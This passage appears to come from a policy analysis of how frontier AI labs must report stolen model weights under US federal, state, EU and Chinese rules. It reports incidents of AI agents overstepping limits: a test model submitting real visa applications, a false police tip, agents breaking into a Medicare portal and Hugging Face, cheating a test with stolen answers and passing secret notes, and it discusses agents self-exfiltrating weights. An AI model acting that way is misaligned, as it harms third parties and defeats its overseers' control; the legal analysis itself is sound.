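The word "solely" limits the protection considerably. CISA points out that a state regulator can act on the same facts if it gets them from another source. An investor could still sue the lab for poor security and demand its logs, emails and internal investigation notes, since the lab did not create them solely for the report. Lawyers should keep the drafting of the report separate from the technical investigation, but copying the investigation's records into the report does not protect the originals.

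Although the reports are confidential, CISA will have to make them available to other appropriate federal agencies within 24 hours. It must remove the victim's name before sharing the information with infrastructure operators or the public, but there are so few frontier labs that readers might guess which one had its weights stolen.

### What a lab can report now

CISA accepts voluntary reports through its website. On 9 November 2026 it announced a more detailed form, which asks whether an incident involved malware, hacking, social engineering (tricking staff) or an insider. According to Mascellino, the form also describes an intruder's actions using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and CISA hopes this will help it connect attacks that would otherwise look unrelated. A lab that suspects a state is behind a theft has good reason to want the incident compared with others.

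The U.S. Code gives voluntary reports to CISA the same protections as mandatory ones. On a plain reading, these protections are already in force, because Congress delayed mandatory reporting until the final rule but did not delay the provision on voluntary reports. The bar on lawsuits is less certain, because it refers to reports that comply with a rule that does not yet exist.

A lab can also ask for protection under an older programme, Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII), by attaching an express statement that it is submitting the information voluntarily and expects protection. Under the U.S. Code (2024), state and local governments that receive the material cannot release it under their public records laws or pass it on without the submitter's written consent. They may use it only to protect critical infrastructure or to pursue a crime. Submitting it does not waive privilege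 either. But the programme covers information about critical infrastructure, so the doubt about a lab's status could arise here too. A lab should ask for PCII protection as well as relying on CIRCIA, and have its lawyers settle the statement's wording before an incident.

The FBI is the better agency to contact first if the lab wants the thief traced, because it leads investigations, but reports to it have weaker legal protection. CIRCIA's safe harbour is for reports to CISA, and a lab that tells only the FBI may not be covered. The FBI can often withhold investigative files and trade secrets from the public under general exemptions, but these do not stop a regulator from using what it learns. The sensible course is to report to both agencies on the same day and send CISA a full written account.

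Once the final CIRCIA rule takes effect, the U.S. Code will require any federal agency that receives a cyber incident report to pass it to CISA within 24 hours. CISA will have to follow any stricter confidentiality rules that bind that agency.

### The 2015 information-sharing law

CIRCIA covers reports to government. If OpenAI wants to send Google the traces of an intruder that might be in both companies' systems, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is more useful. People often call this law "CISA 2015", but a different law created the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

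Reporting under the 2015 Act is voluntary. The Act protects companies that exchange technical signs of an attack (such as the addresses an intruder used) and the measures that stop it, whether with each other or with the government. Companies that follow the Act's rules are protected from lawsuits over monitoring their own systems and sharing what they find. The Act also exempts these exchanges from antitrust law, which matters for labs because they are direct competitors and regulators might otherwise question their private talks. The exemption does not cover discussing prices or dividing up customers.

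When a company shares information with a state, federal law exempts that information from state disclosure laws and bars the state from using it to regulate lawful activity. Regulators can still draw on shared information when they write general cybersecurity rules.

The Act was in force in early December 2026, under a renewal that ends on 11 December. Its original ten-year term ran out on 1 October 2025, and on 12 November Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data*. Since then it has had short renewals and lapses. On 8 December the House introduced a spending bill that would briefly extend it again, as Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

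Few people seem to oppose the Act itself. The Trump administration wants to renew it, and 35 business groups asked Congress on 1 November for a ten-year extension, arguing that AI has shortened the time between finding a software flaw and attacking it. The House version of the annual defence bill includes that extension, but the Senate version does not. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee. Starks (2026) reports in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that Paul wants any long renewal to come with limits on CISA, the agency, which he says has threatened free speech.

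If a lab discovered a theft while the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 had lapsed, it could still report to CISA with CIRCIA's protection, but its lawyers might hold back a message to a rival lab for days while they considered the risk. Labs should agree in advance what they will share if the Act is not in force.

### Duplicate reports and CISA's capacity

Companies complain that CIRCIA will add another report to those they already owe. Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule* (2024) criticised the proposal for expanding federal reporting without aligning it with existing requirements. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a panel held by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, heard that one incident at a utility can require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions.

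Congress exempted companies from reporting to CISA if they must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar timeframe and the two agencies have an agreement to share it. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Nobody outside government can check that until the text is public. The exemption does not affect reports to US states or foreign governments, or the public statement that securities law may require from a publicly traded lab.

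The objection about capacity is harder to answer. In September 2026, CISA was about to fill hundreds of critical vacancies while finishing the rule (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). A single employee had sent all of its ransomware warnings until he resigned. In response to fears that it will receive too many reports, CISA says the Act's threshold already excludes routine and minor incidents. That may be true, but frontier labs would send very few reports in any case. To handle those reports, the agency needs a handful of people who understand what a stolen model can do and can act the same night, and hiring hundreds of general staff may not provide them.

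The Act also requires CISA to protect the reports at least to the federal standard for "moderate impact" systems, the middle of three levels. A state that can break into a frontier lab might well be able to read a report held at that level and learn that the lab had noticed the intrusion. Before CISA published the 2024 proposal, a commenter asked for the legal protections to continue to apply if a report is stolen or leaked. Even if they do, they would not keep the intruder from learning that it had been noticed. While an intruder may still be active, a lab should ask CISA how it will store the report and offer to give the most sensitive details in person.

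## The 2026 White House reporting directive and the bills in Congress

On 9 October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that President Trump had just created, told AI companies that they must report incidents involving their models immediately. A theft of model weights probably counts. But in its statement the Force cited no law, named no office to receive reports and did not promise to keep them confidential. A lab that discovers a theft should tell the Force promptly and briefly, and put the details in a legally protected report to CISA.

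### Voluntary contact before October

Until October, federal policy relied on labs to cooperate voluntarily. On 5 May 2026 the administration announced agreements that gave the Commerce Department's AI testing centre early access to new models from several leading developers, according to the accounting firm EY.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order also disclaims any authority to require developers to get a licence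 or permit for a model. The administration had shelved an earlier draft after White House officials and companies worried that it would hold back innovation, according to EY.

These arrangements deal mainly with new models before release, so a lab could let the government test every model without telling it that one had been stolen.

Trump signed two more documents on 29 September. One was an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". It gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The definition was not yet due when the Force made its demand of "SI companies" ten days after the order.

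The other was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the companies accepted:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
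2. An internal team checks that those controls work.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

All reports in this scheme go to the company's board, and none of the four layers requires a company to tell the government about an incident. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026), the task force's job was to put the accord into practice, and its chairman could let industry leaders set up their own body to write safety and security standards.

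### Three late notices

The policy changed after a series of incidents in which labs' models acted without permission and the affected governments learned of it late.

| Incident | When it happened | When the affected body heard |
|---|---|---|
| An Anthropic test model filed visa applications with the US State Department | One in May 2026, 19 in August | 8 October |
| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | July | About two months later |
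| An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal | June | September |

Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model submitted the visa applications during a test. Anthropic had asked it to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. A department official said that nobody had compromised its systems.

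The Philadelphia tip also did little direct harm, since the police site marked it as spam, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable" (Fortune, October 2026, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*). Australia's prime minister similarly called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, November 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

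An earlier duty to report would not have helped much with the visa applications. Anthropic took about four months to notice the first application. It discovered the incidents in late September and contacted the State Department on 8 October, perhaps one or two weeks later. Faster reporting could have removed only that second delay, because the first depended on Anthropic's monitoring. The same is true of thefts, which can also go unnoticed for months.

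In all three cases the lab was the source of the problem and someone else was the victim. After a theft, the lab is the main victim, at least at first, and outside agencies may have no sign that anything is wrong. The Force wrote its demand with cases in mind where the victim is outside the lab, which explains much of what the demand omits.

### What the Force told companies

The Force's leaders gave their statement to Axios, which printed it in full. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the administration's approach had until then been voluntary, at least in name. The leaders now wrote that notification and remediation were "not optional" and called them "a critical national security obligation". They expected all AI companies to:

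- report incidents involving their models immediately;
- cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement;
- repair any damage and help the people affected;
- put safeguards in place so that the same thing does not happen again.

The leaders did not explain when "immediately" begins. A lab could sensibly use CIRCIA's starting point, a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and call the same day. Waiting until it knows what the thief took would be hard to defend, because the leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification".

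The Force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon undersecretary for research and engineering, in charge of building a reporting system for labs. The system should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and other problems, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael was still discussing reporting procedures with the companies in November.

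### Whether a theft of weights counts

On a plain reading, the theft of a model is an "incident involving" that model, so a lab should assume that the October demand covers it. But the context suggests otherwise, because the leaders were responding to models that had misbehaved, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes the demand as applying to "rogue behavior" by companies' products. Michael's assignment is better evidence of what the government wants, because it refers to "breaches" and "hacks", which would ordinarily include a break-in by a thief.

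A second federal document defines incidents more narrowly. On 16 October, NIST (the government's standards institute), the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for labs that train and test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. It deals with "SI control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or controls, without instruction from the operator or an adversary. The agencies distinguish these from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or information is the target and AI need not be involved.

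This has an odd result for model weights, because the same loss can fall inside or outside the definition depending on who started it.

| Event | October demand | "SI control incident"? |
|---|---|---|
| A spy breaks in and copies the weights | Probably covered | No |
| An outsider tricks the lab's own agent into sending out the weights | Probably covered | No, because an adversary directed the agent |
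| An agent copies its own weights to another machine without instructions | Covered | Yes |
| A hacker reads staff messages and takes training methods | Doubtful | No |

The agencies treat the third case as a real possibility and advise labs to pay particular attention to channels through which an agent could copy model weights. In the first hours, a lab may not know whether its agent acted alone or on a hidden instruction from outside. It should not wait to find out before calling anyone, because either way a copy of the model is outside its control.

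The largest gap is the theft of research secrets. If the 2023 intrusion into OpenAI happened today, the company could argue that the October demand did not apply because the hacker had read about its models but had not accessed them. The practices would not apply either. Michael could close this gap by listing stolen training methods, code and designs among the incidents to report.

### Whom to tell, and whether it stays secret

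Until Michael's system is running, labs have no published form for these reports and no single address to send them to. Anthropic contacted the State Department first, because its model had used that department's website, and contacted the Force the next day. A lab reporting a theft would have no such obvious agency to contact first.

Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. He leads it with Michael; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. Clayton's position is useful after a suspected theft by a state, since the intelligence agencies may already know something about the thief. But with Ferguson among the leaders, a report to the Force could reveal a lab's security failures to the FTC without the protection that CIRCIA gives to reports made to CISA. That is a reason for caution,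 because the FTC can take companies to court over poor data security.

The leaders also showed little interest in secrecy, telling Anthropic that they expected "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". That was reasonable for visa applications that had already stopped and a tip that could have misled a murder inquiry. But in a theft where the intruder is still inside the network, immediate public disclosure would warn the intruder, and the statement makes no exception for such a case.

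The practices published a week later separate three tasks: coordinating with affected parties, notifying government and sharing information publicly. That is a better basis for handling a theft, since a lab can notify government at once and hold back public disclosure. A lab reporting to the Force should ask in writing, with reasons, for permission to delay any public statement. It can limit this first notice to a few facts: that it believes someone has taken a model, roughly when, whether the intruder may still be present and whom to call. It can then send the technical account to CISA and the FBI.

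### Legal force and penalties

The October demand is not a statute, regulation or executive order. The Force cited a "memorandum of understanding" with the frontier labs, presumably the accord signed ten days earlier, and told companies to honour their obligations. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino notes. It also covers only the companies that signed it, while the Force addressed all AI companies.

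Creating a fine would require a new law from Congress or an agency rule under an existing law, not just a statement from a White House task force. Stan, citing Bloomberg's account from the White House, reports that the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting. Curi and colleagues note that the leaders did not explain how they would enforce the demand or what would happen to a company that ignored it.

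A lab would still be unwise to ignore the directive. The federal government buys AI services and tests new models before release, so it can hurt a company without fining it. Failing to report an incident would also look bad later to a judge or a congressional committee, after the White House had publicly described reporting as a national security obligation.

Criminal law creates a different problem for labs whose own agents have caused harm. In the June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers illegally, according to Latham & Watkins. A lab that reports its agent entered someone else's network may therefore be giving prosecutors evidence against itself, although they would normally have to show intent. A lab reporting a theft by an outsider does not face this problem and worries mainly that regulators and investors will blame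 its security.

### The November advice on liability

In November the Force reportedly tried to reduce that worry. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that officials at a closed White House meeting advised federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that voluntarily disclose critical security incidents. The limits would last 12 months, possibly longer. The officials reportedly argued that existing standards for taking action against companies may be outdated and may discourage companies from sharing information.

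This account is weak evidence because it comes from an article by Emergent, which sells AI tools for building websites and apps, and relies on one unnamed administration official. The article dates the meeting to 14 November, a Saturday, but also calls it "the Thursday meeting". The substance is plausible, since companies had an obvious reason to ask for such a promise after the October demand, but a lab should treat the advice as unconfirmed.

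Even if the account is accurate, officials only advised agencies to act. Each agency would have to adopt its own limits, and a lab could not rely on them until it had seen that agency's policy in writing. Federal agencies also cannot promise anything on behalf of state attorneys general, foreign regulators or investors who sue. CIRCIA's protections are much more secure because Congress wrote them into law.

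This protection is for companies that report "voluntarily," so a lab that reports because of the October demand might not qualify, unless the Force has softened its claim that reporting is not optional. Any agency that adopts the advice should make clear that reports to the Force count.

A fair objection to a liability limit of this kind is that a lab could ignore basic security, report the resulting theft, and escape the consequences. An agency can meet most of this objection by following CIRCIA and protecting only the report, not the underlying facts. A wider promise not to punish the failure itself would be harder to justify, and a lab with a very serious failure might hide it anyway.

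### The bills in Congress

Only Congress can turn the October demand into a duty with a deadline, a penalty and legal protection for the report. Several bills would move toward this, but none has become law.

The AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to report to the Commerce Department, and the report would go to Congress within another 48 hours. Commerce is a reasonable choice because its AI centre already tests frontier models, and its staff could judge what a thief might do with one. But seven days is more than twice CIRCIA's 72 hours, and a stolen model could be in use well before the report arrived. Seven days suits a careful account of what went wrong better than a first alert, so the law would work best if it also required a short notice within a day or so.

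Telling Congress about a theft lets legislators ask what officials are doing, even if an administration would prefer to keep it quiet for diplomatic reasons or to avoid embarrassment. But more people then learn of the theft while investigators may still be watching the intruder. If a lab reported on the seventh day, Congress could know by the ninth, before anyone had removed the thief from the lab's network. Sending notices about stolen weights only to the intelligence committees, which routinely handle classified material, would keep most of the benefit at less risk.

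A bipartisan Senate bill is narrower. Vincent (2026) reported in October, in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, that it would direct the secretary of defense to create new reporting requirements for large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance. A requirement tied to defence work is easier to enforce than a White House statement because a contractor has business to lose. But it would not cover labs that sell nothing to the Pentagon, even though their weights may be just as dangerous in the wrong hands.

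The FRONTIER Act and the American AI Security Act are also before Congress. Anyone judging whether one of these bills would work for a theft should check its text for the following:

- Does its definition of an incident include theft by an outsider or an employee? A bill that borrowed the agencies' definition of a control incident would leave out most thefts of weights and nearly all thefts of research secrets.
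- What event starts the deadline? "Reasonable belief" is workable, while a deadline counted from the break-in itself could expire before the lab knew anything.
- Can the agency that receives the report store it securely and read it the same night?
- Does the bill exempt reports from public records requests and stop regulators from using them against the company, as CIRCIA does?
- Can the lab delay a public statement while an intruder is active, and who decides when the delay ends?
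- Would the bill replace state reporting laws or add to them?

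## Reporting to US states and the European Union

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that makes frontier labs report serious incidents to the state. None of these laws requires a lab to report a theft of model weights unless the theft leads to a death or injury. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers gives the labs that signed it five days to report a serious security breach, and it lists the exfiltration of weights as an example.

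### What the three states require

Only California's law, SB 53, was in force in early December 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same date for Illinois's SB 315. All three apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. They also share a term for what a lab must report, a "critical safety incident", but they differ on who receives the report and how soon:

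- Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a lab reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident.
- Under the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. It has 72 hours from determining that an incident has occurred, or from learning enough to reasonably believe so.
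- Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, it reports to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

A lab's report gives the date of the incident, explains why it qualifies and describes it in a "short and plain statement". Reports through the states' systems also indicate whether the incident arose from the lab's own internal use of a model. The lab does not have to explain how an intruder got in or which defences failed, so an official with only the required information could not warn another lab what to look for. CIRCIA will require both explanations.

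All three states exempt these reports from public records requests. Each state must also produce a yearly anonymised, aggregated summary of the incidents it has reviewed. California's summaries start in January 2027, New York's in January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. The summaries go to the governor and legislators, and must leave out anything that would compromise a lab's security or trade secrets.

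The reports are better protected from public disclosure than from use by officials. CIRCIA bars the government from using a report against the company that sent it, but none of the three reporting provisions does. In Illinois, labs report directly to the Attorney General, the official who can sue them for breaking the law.

The fines for failing to report are small for a frontier lab. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A frontier lab is more likely to comply because it fears the publicity than because it fears the fine.

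### Why stealing the weights is not enough

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any of four things:

1. unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
2. harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from certain dangerous actions by a model;
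3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The RAISE Act and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same definition. If a spy copies a lab's weights and nobody is hurt, the lab doesn't have to report the theft under any of these laws. It would have to report only after learning that the stolen model had injured someone. Since the lab cannot monitor the stolen copy, it might never find out.

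The states' separate 24-hour rule does not fill this gap. It requires a lab to tell the police or another suitable authority about a critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a theft counts as a critical safety incident only if it has already hurt someone, and a theft of research secrets does not count even then. A model that deceived its developer in order to copy out its own weights might qualify under the definition's fourth category. A lab may therefore have to report a theft by its own model but not one by a foreign intelligence service.

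The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 listed the theft of model weights as a safety incident if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if no such harm had yet occurred. The final version, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026, replaced that definition with California's. Having one definition in three states makes compliance easier for labs, but legislators dropped the most useful part of New York's definition to get it, the coverage of thefts that had not yet caused critical harm.

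A lab could still tell a state about a theft, but it should check the secrecy rules first. The public records exemptions cover reports of critical safety incidents. A theft that has hurt nobody is not one, so a journalist could argue that the exemptions do not apply, which would leave the lab relying on general exceptions for trade secrets or security. It is safer to send the first written account to CISA as a voluntary report, which CIRCIA protects.

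SB 53 also bars a large developer from making materially misleading statements about how it follows its own published safety framework, which must describe how it secures unreleased weights. A lab that knows about a theft and keeps advertising that security is taking a legal risk. The law penalises a large developer for not following its framework, so if the framework promises to report any theft of weights within three days, California can enforce that promise.

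SB 53 also protects some employees who report concerns. Its whistleblower rules use a wider definition of "critical safety incident" that includes thefts of weights causing "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition affects only which employees are protected, and an engineer whose job is to guard the weights probably is. The lab cannot punish a protected employee for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Hiding a theft does not by itself violate SB 53, so an employee who reports a hidden theft would usually need reasonable grounds to believe there was such a danger.

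### Was the Hugging Face incident reportable?

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the first prominent test of these definitions. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) concluded that OpenAI was arguably not required to report it under any of the three laws, even assuming all three applied.

Nobody was hurt and the losses were limited, so only the deception category was left. Arnold and Llerena took its conditions in turn:

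- *Deception against the developer.* The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide it.
- *Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.* This condition was arguably met. The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, but OpenAI had not designed it to produce an attack on a real company.
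- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* This was the hardest condition to satisfy, because a break-in with little financial damage is a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in losses.

Some facts that came out later support the case for deception. Forlini reported that the agents had passed secret notes to one another for months. These facts do little to show that the third condition was met, and a lab has to report only if all three are met.

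California reached the same result. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state officials said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, said in the article that Governor Newsom should have signed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. That bill would have required a report within 72 hours if a theft of model weights demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

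Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, that OpenAI had asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request is welcome, though OpenAI has already disclosed its worst incident and would lose little if its rivals had to disclose theirs.

OpenAI had no duty to report the incidents, but California's attorney general still subpoenaed the company over them, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. He then sued OpenAI in November, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Other labs will know about the lawsuit when they decide whether to disclose an incident publicly and voluntarily.

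### Proposals to cover theft without harm

Arnold and Llerena want states to require reports of "issues of the highest concern, like model theft or loss of control" even if nobody has been harmed. They argue mainly that reporting exists to produce information, so a law defeats its purpose if a lab must establish the danger before it has to report. The government will hear about an incident that kills dozens of people even without a reporting requirement.

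This argument is especially strong for theft, because investigators with good logs can often establish whether someone copied a file, whereas lawyers can dispute for months whether a model "deceived" anyone. The Frontier Model Forum's concern that broad definitions would overwhelm officials with reports hardly applies, since successful thefts of frontier weights should be very rare.

Speed and secrecy are more serious problems. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a lab could send a simple notice first and a full account later if reporting quickly would hinder containing an incident. They also want clear confidentiality rules. But a lab robbed by a foreign government might still have to send that notice to four agencies in three states, and each copy gives the intruder another chance to learn that the lab has detected the theft. Arnold and Llerena accept that states often lack the expertise for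 national security cases and expect the federal government to lead on them.

Ideally, a single federal report would also satisfy the states. All three laws allow this by letting a lab comply through a federal rule that the state has approved as equivalent, though the lab would still have to send New York a copy. CIRCIA may not qualify, because the federal rule must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and CIRCIA deals with cyber incidents in general. Until Congress passes a suitable law, adding theft to the state laws is better than leaving it out.

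*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends going further by requiring reports of near misses. These could include an attempted theft in which the lab stopped the intruder just before the weights left its network. The brief also recommends piloting safe harbour schemes to encourage early and candid reports.

California will probably have to pass another law to change its definition. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review definitions every year, starting by January 2027, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, says California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

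### The EU's duty to report serious incidents

The EU AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Under Article 55, developers of these models must report serious incidents and possible ways to correct them "without undue delay" to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. This duty has applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

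The Act defines a serious incident by its results, much as the American states do. An incident or malfunction of an AI system must lead, directly or indirectly, to one of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A thief who copies the weights and does nothing with them does not obviously cause any of these harms. The lab might count its loss of exclusive control over something very valuable as serious harm to its property, but a lab that preferred not to report the theft could easily argue otherwise.

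The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, is more specific. A lab that has signed its safety and security chapter must send an initial report within a fixed time of becoming aware that its model was involved in an incident:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
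| A serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to trigger a report, so the lab can't wait until it has finished investigating. The initial report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved, the lab's response and what the lab thinks the authorities should do. The lab then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. As with CIRCIA, it isn't clear when a theft of weights would count as resolved.

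The Code refers to breaches that a model's involvement "led to", which describes an AI agent copying itself out of the lab better than a spy copying files. But the Code also mentions "(self-)exfiltration", which covers both, and a lab would look foolish if it relied on the narrower reading after losing its best model. A signatory should therefore treat five days as the deadline for reporting any theft of weights. It is less clear whether the deadline applies to stolen research secrets, because the thief may not have touched a model.

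### Who is bound and who can read the report

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the reporting deadlines, and Meta refused to sign. Signing is voluntary and gives a lab a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act. Meta has the same legal duty to report without undue delay but must find its own way to demonstrate compliance. If Meta took three weeks to report a theft of weights, the European Commission would probably ask why it needed so much longer than the labs that signed.

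EU reports are confidential, but less firmly than American ones. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and security interests, and it lets them share information with non-EU governments under confidentiality agreements. The Act does not exempt incident reports from the EU's general law on access to documents, so anyone can request a report from the Commission, which can refuse on grounds such as public security or commercial interests. Neither the Act nor the Code requires a yearly public summary like those in the American laws.

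The FBI could ask a lab to keep an incident confidential when the lab's five-day deadline for reporting it in Europe is close. The Code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances, and an active investigation of a foreign intelligence service seems a good example. The lab should get the FBI's request in writing and tell the AI Office as soon as it can that a report is coming. If the intruder also took Europeans' personal data, EU data protection law sets a separate 72-hour deadline for telling a national regulator.

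### Limits of the EU duty

OpenAI formally notified the EU's AI Office of the Hugging Face break-in, though the law in California, where the company is based, did not require it to notify the state. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

That warning is worth taking seriously because the Act's definition requires harm to have already happened. If OpenAI had caught its agents after they escaped from the test but before they reached Hugging Face, it would have learned nearly as much about the danger and might have had nothing to report. A lab that discovered the theft of a model before the thief used it might also have nothing to report under the Act, although the Code would probably still require its signatories to report the theft.

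A report also does not guarantee a thorough investigation. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation of an incident, or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry. The Commission can question developers, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November it had questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. After a theft, other labs might need the traces the intruder left within hours, and the EU's reporting rules do not ensure that they would get them.

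### China's deadlines of a few hours

China has much shorter deadlines. Its National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, require most companies to report a serious incident within four hours to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour. A company that does not yet know the cause can report the basic facts and add the rest later. It must send a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

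The Chinese rules cover cyber incidents in general and rank them partly by financial loss. The duty to report begins at the second-lowest of four levels, which includes incidents with direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and data thefts that pose a fairly serious threat to national security. A theft of weights from a leading Chinese lab could well meet the national security criterion, but it is unclear how officials would calculate the financial loss when the lab still has the file. The rules apply to networks in China, so they would rarely bind an American lab.

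A company can be sure of very little after four hours, so some of these reports must be wrong. Two features of the approach are still worth copying. Companies must require their security and maintenance suppliers, by contract, to tell them promptly about incidents, which would help a lab whose weights are stored on another company's machines. Officials can also reduce or waive penalties for a company that had reasonable defences and reported on time. However, a Chinese company has less reason than an American one to expect the state to keep its report from the security services.

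The table below compares the rules for a theft in which an outsider copies the weights and nobody is hurt.

| Rules | Recipient | Clock | Secrecy | Is the theft covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary | No |
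| Illinois, SB 315 (from January 2027) | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | 72 hours from reasonable belief | Exempt from public records law; anonymised yearly summary | No |
| EU AI Act, for labs outside the Code | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | "Without undue delay" | Confidential, but the public can request documents | Doubtful |
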